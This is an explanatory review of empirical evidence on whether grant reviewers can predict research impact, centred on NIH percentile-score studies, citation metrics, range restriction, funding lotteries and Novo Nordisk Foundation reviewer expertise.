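# Can scientific impact be predicted in advance? The empirical evidence

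## What it means to predict scientific impact

Predicting scientific impact means estimating how much influence a piece of research will have before anyone can observe that influence. Grant panels do this when they choose among proposals, journal and conference reviewers when they choose among manuscripts, and researchers when they choose among projects. Most studies measure impact by citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, and some use patents, practical use or expert opinion. The predictive validity of such forecasts is how closely scores given beforehand track the outcomes measured afterwards.

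*External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) found only 48 studies that compared grant reviewers' decisions with an outside measure of quality or impact. Sixty-nine percent relied on counts of publications and citations, and only a quarter used more than one measure. Most detected at least some predictive validity, but many of the effects were small, and several studies suggested that reviewers can tell poor proposals from better ones but cannot rank the best. Counting the positive studies doesn't show how strong the prediction was. To judge that, one needs to know what the reviewers were trying to forecast, when they did so, and what a forecaster with no knowledge would have scored.

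### Targets and timing

Impact is different from validity, which is whether a research finding is true. Researchers usually test validity by replication, repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. A sound result may interest nobody, and a false one may attract a large literature, some of it written to refute the result. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) points to evidence that even studies with more than 1,000 citations often fail to hold up. (The "predictive validity" in the title is a property of the scores, not of the findings.) *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* (Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, 2019) argues that citations reflect aspects of impact and relevance, but that there is no evidence they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. Skill at predicting which findings will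 replicate therefore doesn't establish skill at predicting which work will be influential.

Forecasters can also predict something narrower, the result of a planned experiment, such as whether a drug will lower blood pressure more than a placebo. These forecasts are easy to score because the result comes soon and is usually clear. But a correct forecast doesn't show whether the result matters, and an experiment whose outcome everybody can foresee may hardly be worth running.

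How hard it is to predict impact depends on when the prediction is made. Before funding, a panel has a plan, a budget and the applicants' record, but no results. A reviewer at publication has the finished paper, so much of the remaining uncertainty is about how other researchers will receive it. Some years after publication, early citations make the forecast easier but also less useful, since the money has already been spent. An accurate forecast at this stage is weak evidence that anyone could have made the same forecast from the proposal.

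Judgments made before funding are also harder to evaluate because the funding decision may change the outcome. Funded applicants mostly go on to publish somewhat more and collect more citations than unfunded ones. Gallo and Glisson note that it is hard to tell how much of that gap the panel foresaw and how much the funding caused. A clean test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores and later compare their results. According to Lindner and Nakamura, as of 2015 nobody had run such a test at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research.

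### Better than chance

Suppose a panel ranks five projects from 1 (best) to 5. Ten years later, the same projects rank second, third, fourth, first and fifth by actual impact. The panel got the order roughly right except for its fourth choice, which had the most impact. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.4. Correlation, written r, measures linear association on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear association. Its square is the share of variance explained. Here that share is 0.16, so a linear relationship with the panel's ranking leaves 84% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

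Where the outcome is a plain success or failure, the AUC ("area under the curve") is often more convenient. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Suppose we count the projects that finished first and second as successes and the other three as failures, which gives six pairs of one success and one failure. The two successes were the panel's first and fourth choices. The first choice outranks all three failures and the fourth outranks only one, so four of the six pairs are in the right order. The AUC is therefore 0.67, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made the same calculation for a reader who rated brain scans of 51 abnormal and 58 normal cases. With one point for each correctly ordered pair and half a point for each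 tie, the reader earned 2,642 points from 2,958 pairs, for an AUC of 0.893. The AUC cannot detect overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the predictions, so a forecaster who halves every probability keeps the same score.

A high rate of correct answers is weak evidence of predictive skill by itself. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) followed 2,088 conference papers from 2017 and found that 12.8% of them, the base rate, had at least 100 citations after five years. Anyone who answered "no" for every paper would have been right 87% of the time but would have identified none of the highly cited papers. Their AUC would have been 0.5, the same as random guessing, because identical forecasts leave every paper tied.

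The Brier score evaluates the forecast probabilities themselves. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) defines it as the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives two papers an 80% chance each, and sees one succeed and one fail, scores (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34. A forecast of 50% for both would have scored 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability rather than exaggerating it.

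A forecaster who studies no individual case can still quote the base rate p every time. A share p of the cases succeed, each at a cost of (1 - p)², and a share 1 - p fail, each at a cost of p². The average is

p(1 - p)² + (1 - p)p² = p(1 - p).

Forecasting the base rate p for every question gives an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower scores are better. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.1. A score of 0.09 may therefore reflect no skill, while 0.20 on evenly balanced questions is a real improvement. Gallo and Glisson reanalysed 227 biomedical grants, of which 33% yielded no publications. Forecasting a 33% chance of no publication for every grant would have scored about 0.22 without reading the applications.

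This benchmark slightly overstates how well an uninformed forecaster would do, because nobody knows the exact base rate in advance. Brier (1950) recognized this when he introduced the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecaster scored about 0.10 on today's scale. Brier's own numbers are twice as large because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and forecasting 20% every time, a plausible guess from past weather, would have scored 0.22.

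Even a forecaster who knew every project's exact chance of success would usually have a Brier score above zero. If those chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecaster would typically score 0.167, according to Hoessly's simulations. If every project had nearly the same chance, knowing the exact chances would barely improve on predicting the base rate. So when a panel fails to beat the benchmark, we can't tell from the score alone whether the panel is poor at predicting or the outcomes are mostly luck.

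### What a citation count measures

Citation counts are popular because they are plentiful and easy to obtain, but their meaning is less clear. *Citation Statistics* (Adler, Ewing and Taylor, 2009), a report for three international bodies in mathematics and statistics, draws on earlier work by Cozzens, who distinguished citations that acknowledge an intellectual debt from rhetorical ones, which merely point the reader to background or to a convenient statement of a known result. Cozzens thought most citations were rhetorical. Other citations warn readers about a flawed paper. Some important results are cited less because later work absorbs them so quickly that researchers cite the later work instead. Review articles tend to collect more citations than original research, according to Imperial College London's *Citation metrics*, and retracted papers can go on being cited.

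Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about how much 17,154 of their references had influenced them, and found that 54% had little or no influence. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times more likely to reflect substantial influence, so raw counts may understate the lead of the top papers. This is partly because a citation count helps cause the influence it is supposed to measure. In an experiment within the survey, showing readers a low citation count lowered their opinion of a paper's quality, and readers read papers more superficially when they think the quality is poor.

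Citation counts also depend on the field and on how long citations are counted. Adler and colleagues found that in mathematics, roughly 90% of citations to a journal fall outside the two-year window used for the standard journal impact factor, the average number of citations per recent article. In *Citations*, Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues (2016) regard short-term citations as a currency at the research front, where claims are often transitory, and think long-term citations are a better indication of what a field has absorbed. A fair comparison therefore uses papers from the same field and year.

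A newer defect is references made up by language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that Sakai and colleagues found nearly 300 published papers, most from 2025, with at least one such reference. A reference to a nonexistent paper doesn't add to any real paper's citation count, so the direct damage to impact measurement is probably still small.

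Even if citation counts were flawless, they would be hard to average. In Frachtenberg's sample of computer systems papers, the mean was 55 citations and the median 23. Three quarters of the papers had 53 or fewer, below the mean. Seven had over 1,000, and one had 5,229. That paper alone would contribute more than 100 citations to the average of a funder's fifty-paper portfolio. Computer systems is not unusual in this respect. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016) reports Albarrán and colleagues' finding that 9–10% of articles accounted for about 44% of all citations.

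Adler and colleagues compared two American Mathematical Society journals, one averaging 0.846 citations per article and the other 0.434. A random paper from the less-cited journal had a 62% chance of matching or beating a random paper from the other. Many of those matches are ties at zero, which inflates the figure somewhat, but the result still shows that an average twice as high reveals little about a single paper. Careful studies therefore often compare ranks or logarithms of citations, or test whether a paper reached the top 10% of its field and year.

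### Range restriction

Outcomes usually exist only for work that somebody selected. Rejected proposals mostly produce no papers to count, and Lindner and Nakamura found that 97% of the funded NIH applications they examined had scored in the best 30% of their review group. Scores differ little within such a narrow band, while luck and everything else that affects the outcome vary about as much as they do across all applications. This effect, called range restriction, weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes even though the scores are no less informative.

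If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among the selected divided by the spread among all, the correlation one observes among the selected is

r' = ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²).

If r = 0.4 and selection halves the spread, then u = 0.5 and the numerator is 0.2. The expression under the root is 1 - 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.88. Its square root is about 0.94, so r' is about 0.21. The share of variance explained drops from 16% to under 5%. Dunbar and Linn (1991) explain in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* that selection on the score leaves the slope of the line unchanged, so one extra point still goes with the same expected gain.

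They also show that selection can reverse a comparison between two predictors. In their example, the score used for selection correlates at 0.50 with later performance, and a rival measure correlates at 0.45. Among the top 30% on the first score, the correlations are 0.29 and 0.33, so the better predictor looks worse because it was used for selection. Any study that compares a panel's scores with another indicator using only funded projects is biased against the panel in the same way.

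R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* describes how to run the formula backwards, using the observed correlation to estimate the correlation for all applicants. In either direction, the formula is exact if the relation between score and outcome is a straight line, outcomes scatter equally widely at every score, and selection depended on the score alone. Raw citation counts may not meet the second condition, since a few very highly cited papers can make the scatter much wider at some scores than at others. The third condition fails when funders weigh other things besides the score. The formula also doesn't correct for noise in the scores themselves, such as two reviewers disagreeing about the same paper.

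In the classic example of this problem, which Lindner and Nakamura recount, Thorndike's screening test for pilots correlated at 0.64 with success in training across all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%. If scores are bell-shaped, selecting the top 13% gives a u of about 0.43, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.34, well above the observed 0.18. Training success was recorded as pass or fail, which fits the formula's straight-line assumption badly and may partly explain the gap.

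*Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman, 1983) tested the correction on real data from 913 schoolchildren, in cases where both kinds of assumption failed. Even with 70% of the children selected, a much milder cut than most grant competitions make, the corrected correlation could be off by as much as 37%. It was still closer to the true correlation than the uncorrected one was in five of the six data sets. In the sixth, where the outcome rose more and more steeply with the score and the scatter narrowed, the correction greatly overestimated the correlation, and the uncorrected correlation was nearly always the better estimate.

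## NIH percentile scores and the later output of funded grants

The largest test of whether grant reviewers can predict impact uses NIH records, from which two teams drew opposite conclusions. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported that grants with better percentile scores produced more papers, citations and patents. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed three quarters of the same grants and concluded that the scores hardly separate one good application from another. The two teams' results are mostly compatible, and they disagree largely about how well scores must predict output to be useful.

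### How panels produce a percentile score

The dispute concerns R01 grants, the NIH's main way of paying for a single research project, typically for up to five years. The NIH sends each application to a study section, a panel of scientists who work in the area. According to Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of these panels, three assigned reviewers first read the application closely and give it preliminary scores. The panel then meets to discuss roughly the better-scoring half of its applications, and every eligible member scores each of those. Members consider the project's significance, approach and novelty, as well as the investigator and the research environment, but the NIH asks them to ignore the budget.

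Some study sections are stricter than others, so the NIH converts each application's average score into a percentile, which is the percentage of applications before that study section with an equal or better average. An application at the 12th percentile is in the top 12% of its study section's applications. Because percentiles only rank applications within a study section, they can't show that one study section received stronger proposals than another.

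The NIH's institutes, most of which cover one area of medicine, then fund applications roughly in order of percentile until the money runs out. Lindner and Nakamura found that among new R01 applications in 2007 and 2008, the institutes funded about 95% of those in the best 10 percentiles, 57% of those between 15 and 20, and 3% of those between 35 and 40. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded if the institutes had followed the scores strictly.

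### Li and Agha's 137,215 grants

Li and Agha studied 137,215 R01 grants funded from 1980 to 2008. Of these, 56% were new projects and the rest were renewals. The average percentile score was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.17. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years of approval, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that either acknowledged the grant or cited one of its papers. Grants had a median of 116 citations and a mean of 291.

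They left out rejected applications to keep the effect of the funding itself out of the comparison. This left only a narrow range of scores to compare (range restriction), since almost all the grants had good scores.

To relate scores to outcomes they used a Poisson regression, a model for counts in which the effect of the score is proportional:

expected citations = exp(b × score + controls).

The controls are other facts about the grant and the applicant that the model holds constant. The coefficient b was -0.0158 with the full set of controls, so each extra (worse) percentile point went with about 1.6% fewer expected citations. For a score one standard deviation worse, the calculation is

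exp(-0.0158 × 10.17) = exp(-0.161) = 0.852,

or 14.8% fewer citations. Simply multiplying 1.58% by 10.17 would give 16%, which is slightly too much because each point takes its share from a number that the previous points have already reduced.

Li and Agha added controls in stages, and each stage tests a different reason the scores might only seem informative. Each row below keeps the controls from the rows above it. The percentages are the declines associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

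| Controls added | Rival explanation | Fewer citations | Fewer publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | Some fields and years yield more papers and citations | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Applicant's earlier papers and citations | Panels merely reward a strong publication record | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Degrees and years since doctorate | Established scientists attract credit regardless of merit | 15.4% | 7.5% |
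| Earlier NIH grants | Panels reward skill at writing proposals | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Institution, gender and ethnicity | Prestige and connections help both scores and citations | 14.8% | 7.3% |

Of the personal characteristics Li and Agha controlled for, only the publication record weakened the association between scores and later output much. With every control except that record, the coefficient was -0.0196, close to the -0.0203 they found with no controls. Panels give better scores to people with better records, but about three quarters of the association remains among applicants who are similar on all the controls. The association was also about as strong for people who had never held an NIH grant as for those who had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels only reward insiders.

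The controls can't rule out every version of that idea. Panel members may know things about an applicant that no publication list contains, such as unpublished results or the quality of the laboratory. When Li and Agha controlled for the publication record in much finer detail, the coefficient shrank again, to -0.0131. A funder needn't care whether the panel's knowledge comes from the proposal or from knowing the applicant, but the difference matters a good deal if the results are used as evidence that experts can judge ideas.

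Panels were somewhat better at predicting exceptional papers than total citations. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16.0% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of their year, 19.1% fewer in the top 1%, 22.1% fewer in the top 0.1%, and about 14% fewer patents. Much of the difference came from the very best scores. Grants near the 0th percentile each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than grants near the 10th, which is about the average number of such papers per grant in the whole dataset. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004.

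In *What does peer review know?*, a review of this literature, Clancy is not very impressed by the result for the best-scored proposals. He reads it as meaning that they are about twice as likely to yield a one-in-a-thousand paper as proposals at the 10th percentile, and thinks that with a really accurate panel they might be ten times as likely. That seems a demanding standard, because if such papers depend mostly on luck, even an ideal panel might not do much better than a factor of two.

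Li and Agha found no sign that, among applicants with similar records, grants with better panel scores produced fewer rarely cited papers. Better-scored grants even produced slightly more papers in the bottom half of the citation distribution. But all of these grants were funded, so the panels had already removed most of the weak applications. The result is therefore compatible with Gallo and Glisson's conclusion, based on several studies, that reviewers are better at spotting poor proposals than at ranking good ones.

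### The reanalysis of the best-scored grants

Fang and colleagues thought Li and Agha's question was of little use to a modern funder. NIH paylines seldom went beyond the 20th percentile, and at some institutes they were near the 10th, so the difficult choices were among applications that everyone agreed were good. Fang and colleagues obtained the data from Li and from Richard Nakamura of the NIH, kept the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, and examined how well the scores predicted the grants' later output.

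Percentile scores predicted the grants' later citations poorly. A straight line through the data explained 0.78% of the variance in citations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09. A random forest, a machine-learning method that can detect curves and thresholds, explained 0.98%, so allowing for a nonlinear relationship barely improved the prediction. When Fang and colleagues split the grants at the median number of citations, the more-cited half (128 citations or more) had an average score of 9.2 and the less-cited half 9.9. The AUC for distinguishing the two halves by score was 0.54, where chance would give 0.5.

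They also calculated that if only the better-scoring half of these grants were funded, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. That figure seems slightly too high, because an AUC of 0.54 implies a chance of no more than about 54%.

Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible after rounding, 334 (17%) had no citations, so a superb score guarantees nothing. The figure is less useful for judging the panels' skill, because Fang and colleagues give no matching figure for grants scored 10 or 20. If 17% of those grants also had no citations, the panels had no foresight about failure, but if 30% had none, the panels had quite a lot. Some of the 334 teams may also have published papers without acknowledging the grant.

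Fang and colleagues' strongest claim is that scores are informative only for the best-scored grants. Grants with scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than all those with worse scores, but they found no such difference for scores from 3 to 20, and they describe most applications in this range as indistinguishable. The test was too demanding to show that citations were flat across this range, because it required grants at each score to differ from those at every worse score, including the next one down. Each score had about 4,900 grants on average, and citations varied between grants with a standard deviation of about 600, so the difference between two neighbouring averages would have a typical error of about 12 citations. The overall slope was 9.6 citations per point, and a steady decline of that size would usually have gone unnoticed between neighbouring scores.

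### How both analyses can be right

The slope and the share of variance describe the same relationship in different units. Among the best-scored grants, the standard deviation of the score was about 5.6 points. At 9.6 citations per point, that corresponds to about 54 citations. This is large compared with the median of 128 citations, but it is only 0.09 of the standard deviation in citations, which was roughly 600. Squaring 0.09 gives about 0.8%, the share of variance that Fang and colleagues reported.

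A rough calculation from Li and Agha's figures suggests that percentile scores help little with a single decision. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are bell-shaped, a mean of 291 and a median of 116 imply that the logarithms have a standard deviation of √(2 × ln(291/116)), or about 1.36. Two grants whose scores are one standard deviation apart differ by 14.8% in expected citations, a gap of 0.161 on the logarithmic scale. The difference between two random grants has a standard deviation of 1.36 × √2, or 1.92, on the same scale. The better-scored grant will therefore collect more citations about 53% of the time.

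If one group of 1,000 grants has scores one standard deviation better than another group of 1,000, its average citations are expected to be higher by about 43, with a typical error of about 26. The better-scored group will therefore have the higher average about 95% of the time. An agency that funds thousands of projects can benefit from using the scores, even though they give an individual applicant almost no information.

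Fang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the range of scores, since Li and Agha included grants beyond the 40th percentile, which would have no chance of being funded today. The blog Nintil doubts this, because the curves in Li and Agha's charts slope downwards among the good scores too. Li and Agha's supplementary results support the doubt, since the association grew stronger when they kept only grants with scores of 15 or better, at 2.9% fewer citations per point instead of 1.6%. Grants with scores of 0 to 2 may be responsible for much of that, so the result doesn't settle whether the association holds between 3 and 20.

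Clancy's best guess is that the two teams got different results because they modelled citations differently. Fang and colleagues used raw counts, in which a few grants with thousands of citations dominate the variance, while Li and Agha modelled proportional changes. Clancy prefers the proportional approach for data this skewed, which seems right. But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Agha also ran linear regressions on the raw counts and found 4.1 fewer citations per percentile point with all the controls included.

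The teams also handled year and field differently. Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the award, and they suspected that this made the panels look more accurate than they were. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines tightened, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha test this in their second row of results by comparing only grants from the same study section and year. This reduced the decline in publications with worse scores from 14.6% to 8.8%, but slightly increased the decline in citations. Leaving out year and field also makes the panels look less accurate in one respect. Each panel ranks only the applications it receives, so it cannot predict differences between years and fields, and these differences lower the share of variance that the scores can explain.

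Li and Agha replied to the reanalysis in a comment on the article. Clancy agrees with them on method but thinks both analyses show the scores to be "not super informative". The calculations above support this. Panels have some ability to predict the later output of grants, but too little to justify much confidence about any one grant.

### Smaller studies and the question of cost

Two earlier studies found no correlation between percentile scores and the later output of grants. According to Fang and colleagues, the first compared scores with publications for just over 400 renewal applications at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences. In the second, Danthi and colleagues (2014) compared scores with publications and citations for 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and adjusting for many other variables did not change the result.

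The smaller study is weak evidence against the panels. If the true correlation were 0.09, as in the reanalysis, a sample of 400 would fail to detect it more than half the time at the 5% significance level, while a sample of 1,492 would detect it about nine times out of ten. Danthi and colleagues' result is therefore harder to attribute to chance, although the correlation may well be lower in some fields.

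*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) examined 6,873 new cardiovascular grants awarded by the same institute between 1980 and 2011. It counted the articles that ranked in the top 10% by citations among articles of the same topic, type and year, which is a better measure than a raw citation count. The grants yielded 62,468 articles, of which 22% reached the top 10%, more than double the 10% expected of average research. Grants with better percentile scores produced modestly more of these articles, but the AUC was only 0.52, even lower than in the reanalysis by Fang and colleagues.

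Better-scored grants also had larger budgets. When the study divided the number of top-10% articles by the millions of dollars spent, it found no association with the score. This matters to a funder, who could have spent the same money on more, cheaper projects, but it is less clear that it shows a lack of foresight by reviewers. Li and Agha controlled for award size by estimating how citations vary with funding instead of assuming that they rise in proportion to it, and their coefficient barely changed. If doubling a budget raises output by only half, a large grant will look inefficient per dollar even when the panel was right about the idea.

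### What happened when the stimulus paid for lower-scored applications

All these studies share the problem that applications below the payline rarely get money. The American stimulus bill of 2009 provided a partial way around this by giving the NIH $1.7 billion for research projects that it would not normally have funded. Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared these projects with regular ones.

According to Clancy, Park and colleagues found that regular projects produced 13% more publications than stimulus projects. The most-cited paper from a stimulus project had 7% fewer citations than the most-cited paper from a regular project. A regular project had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the top 5% by citations of all papers from these grants, compared with 4% for a stimulus project. In a passage that Nintil quotes, Park and colleagues put the regular projects' advantage per dollar at 17.9%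 for the number of publications and 12.5% for their impact.

Applications that panels had placed below the funding line turned out somewhat worse on average. The comparison is useful because both groups received money and because it covers scores that are rare in ordinary funding data. But Park and colleagues lacked the data to compare applications just above the line with those just below it. Their regular group includes the best-scored grants, where panels seem to predict best. Even so, Clancy points out that the differences are not enormous. The stimulus projects were also unlikely to be typical rejects. Nintil guesses that they scored around 20 to 30, so the study provides little evidence about the large majority of applications, which score worse than that.

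### Whether citations can test peer review at all

Lindner and Nakamura think that none of these correlations is a proper test of the panels. One reason is that the funded project often differs from the one the panel scored, but keeps the same score. Institutes negotiate with applicants before making an award, and may ask them to fix a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment. Funded projects also received smaller budgets and shorter durations than the applicants had requested, with deeper cuts for worse scores.

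Institutes also choose carefully when they fund applications out of rank order. An application funded despite a 38th percentile score has usually impressed someone, so it is probably better than others with the same score. This makes poor scores look less predictive than they are. It probably happened in Li and Agha's data. Among the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, citations rose as scores got worse, which suggests that the officials who overruled the panels chose well.

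Li and Agha considered this kind of selection a minor problem because, they wrote, the NIH funds fewer than 3% of cases out of order. Lindner and Nakamura reported that 15% of awards were made out of order. The two figures may be consistent, since the institutes funded 17.4% of applications in Lindner and Nakamura's data, which makes 15% of awards about 2.6% of applications. But 15% is the relevant figure for a study that contains only awards.

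The deeper budget cuts to lower-scored projects could bias the results in the opposite direction, by reducing those projects' output and making the panels look better at predicting it than they were. Fang and colleagues raise the same concern and add that awards made out of order tend to come late in the fiscal year. Li and Agha's coefficient barely changed after adjusting for the amount of funding, so the effect of the cuts is probably small.

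Lindner and Nakamura also object to judging panels by citations. Many citations are rhetorical, and scientists cite studies with strong, statistically significant results more often than equally relevant studies with weak or null ones. The grants chosen by a panel that favoured careful projects over exciting ones might therefore have low citation counts. Judging panels this way would also give the NIH a reason to fund the kind of work that later fails to replicate.

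Li and Agha's patent results help only a little here. Grants averaged just 0.10 patents that acknowledged them directly. They averaged 4.75 indirect patents, but these are patents that cite the grant's papers, so counting them is another way of counting citations. Li and Agha say they would ideally have used health and survival, but that constructing such measures was beyond the scope of their work.

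This objection to using citations as evidence that peer review panels fail is sound, but it applies equally to using them as evidence that panels succeed.

### Drawing lots among good applications

Because the correlations they found were weak, Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. They argued that this would save time and money, and that funding decisions already feel arbitrary to many scientists under the existing system. New Zealand's Health Research Council had by then adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

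Fang and colleagues' own slope gives an estimate of how many citations such a lottery would lose. Suppose there is enough money for half of the applications in the top 20%. Grants funded by score would have an average percentile of about 5, and grants chosen by lottery about 10. At 9.6 citations per point, that difference comes to 48 citations per grant, or about 16% of the average in Li and Agha's data. Part of the advantage comes from favouring applicants with strong publication records, which a funder could do without a panel. Even so, if we accept citations as the measure, a loss of anything near that size across thousands of grants is hard to call negligible.

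A lottery among the top 20% of applications may also save less than it seems, because reviewers would still have to read every application to find that 20%. The lottery would remove only the work of ranking the finalists. Li and Agha did not include the cost of reviewers' time in their analysis, so their results can't show whether the finer ranking is worth that work.

A funder could avoid some of the loss by funding the few applications with outstanding scores and drawing lots among the other good ones, since both teams found that scores are most informative at the very top. On this evidence, such a mixed system looks better than a lottery across the whole top 20%, though the right cutoff is uncertain.

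Lotteries also face political resistance, which Adrian Barnett discussed in a letter. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by lottery"*, agreed that peer review needs more study and argued that lotteries could help. With random selection, winners and losers are alike on average, so any later difference in their output is due to the funding. If the funder kept the original scores, it could also check how well they predicted results among the randomly chosen winners. Such a lottery would still provide no data on the 80% of applications that never entered the draw.

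## Novo Nordisk Foundation reviewers and the value of specialist knowledge

An NIH percentile score combines the votes of a whole panel, so it can't show whether some members predict better than others. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) could compare reviewers in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* because the Novo Nordisk Foundation gave them the score each reviewer had submitted before the committee met. They describe the Danish foundation as the world's largest private funder of research. They analyzed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018, mostly in the life sciences. Reviewers' scores in general barely predicted what the funded projects produced, but the scores of reviewers who worked on the proposal's topic predicted it fairly well. The study is a July 2024 working paper and apparently has not yet appeared in a journal.

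### Measuring how close a reviewer is to a proposal

The foundation sends each proposal to at least two members of a committee of 5 to 12 scientists, who score it independently on a scale that starts at 1 for excellent. Franzoni and colleagues adjusted the scores for the average in each funding call and sorted them into fifths, numbered from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The foundation funded about 17% of the proposals.

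Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise with BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The researchers calculated this cosine between each proposal's title and summary and the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's earlier papers. One endocrinologist in their data scored 0.93 for a proposal on treating pre-diabetes, 0.78 for one on bowel cancer and 0.41 for one on brain activity. They classed a reviewer as an expert on a proposal if the similarity was in the top quarter, at about 0.83 or more. Below, "specialist" means an expert in this sense, so the same person can be a specialist on one proposal and not on another.

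Specialists may be better reviewers or work in more predictable fields. To help account for this, Franzoni and colleagues gave each of the 72 reviewers a separate baseline in their models, which removes stable differences between reviewers in strictness and field. But mainstream proposals may be both easier to judge and more likely to reach a specialist, and the baselines can't correct for that.

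### Correcting for the outcomes nobody sees

As at the NIH, a proposal funded despite a poor score probably had other merits, which makes the scores look less predictive than they are. Franzoni and colleagues dealt with this by a method that the economist James Heckman introduced in 1979. Suppose the foundation funds a proposal whenever s + u is above zero. Here s is the part of its case that the data capture, such as the score and the size of the request, and u is everything else, such as an impressive discussion in committee. If u follows a standard bell curve, its average among funded proposals is

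λ(s) = φ(s) / Φ(s),

where φ(s) is the height of the bell curve at s and Φ(s) is the area to its left, which is also the predicted chance of funding. For a proposal with a 90% chance, λ is about 0.2. For one that got through with a 10% chance it is about 1.75, so its unrecorded merits were probably considerable.

The first stage of the method estimates each proposal's chance of funding. The second relates the outcomes of funded projects to their scores, with λ as an extra variable. In the model that separates specialists from other reviewers, the coefficient of λ for the logarithm of citations was 0.44. λ is 1.56 higher for a funded project that had a 10% chance of funding than for one that had a 90% chance. If the two projects are otherwise identical, the first therefore has exp(0.44 × 1.56), or about two, times the predicted citations of the second.

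λ is calculated from the score and the other variables already in the second stage, so without another variable, only its curvature would distinguish it from them. The method therefore needs a variable that affects the chance of funding but has no direct effect on the outcome. Franzoni and colleagues used the number of applications the reviewer scored that month, which ranged from 1 to 189. They argue that busy reviewers make noisier judgments, that reviewers have little control over how many proposals they get, and that their workload doesn't change the quality of the research.

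That assumption is plausible but not secure. Workload is high mainly when a call attracts many applications, and a popular call may attract different scientists. The models control for the year, the type of grant and the share of applicants rejected, but not for the applicant's publication record. The account of how workload affects funding is also a little odd. With the same budget, noisier judgments should change which proposals win more than how many. Yet a heavier workload went with a lower chance of funding, which looks more like the effect of more applications competing for the same money. Specialists' scores also predicted outcomes better than other reviewers' scores in ordinary regressions without the correction, so the main contrast doesn't depend on workload, though its size may.

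### Whose scores predicted output

Across all reviewers, a score one fifth worse was associated with about 11% fewer citations, but this result was only marginally significant. Scores had no clear association with the number of publications, citations adjusted for field and year, or attention in the news, policy documents and social media.

A score one fifth worse from a specialist was associated with about 18% fewer publications, 46% fewer citations, 35% fewer field-adjusted citations and 35% less public attention. The paper gives larger figures, such as 63% for citations, because it reports logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. The citation coefficient of -0.625 means a 46% decline, since exp(-0.625) is 0.535. For the other reviewers, the decline in citations was 8% and could easily be due to chance.

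The pattern is visible without any statistical correction. Typical citations in the table below are rough geometric means (averages of the logarithms, converted back into citations).

| Score given before funding | Specialists' evaluations of funded projects | Typical citations | Other reviewers' evaluations of funded projects | Typical citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 413 | 28 | 823 | 42 |
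| 2 | 195 | 14 | 639 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 17 | 132 | 55 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 97 | 34 |
| 5 (worst) | 6 | 3 | 122 | 52 |

Franzoni and colleagues conclude that only specialists' scores are predictive, which is probably too strong. They divided reviewers into four equal groups by how closely their expertise matched the proposal. A score one fifth worse was associated with practically no change in citations for the most distant group, but with declines of 26%, 20% and 51% for the next three, so scores from reviewers in the middle groups seem to be predictive too. The margins of error are also probably too narrow. The 2,495 evaluations of funded projects cover only about 1,000 projects, so the same project's outcome is counted several times, and the paper mentions no adjustment for this.

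Prestige did not improve reviewers' predictions the way knowing the topic did. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores were no more predictive than other reviewers' scores. By contrast, *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* found that in Italy's academic promotion system, which assigns evaluators at random, committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations. Those committees judged people rather than projects, and accomplished scientists may well be better at judging people.

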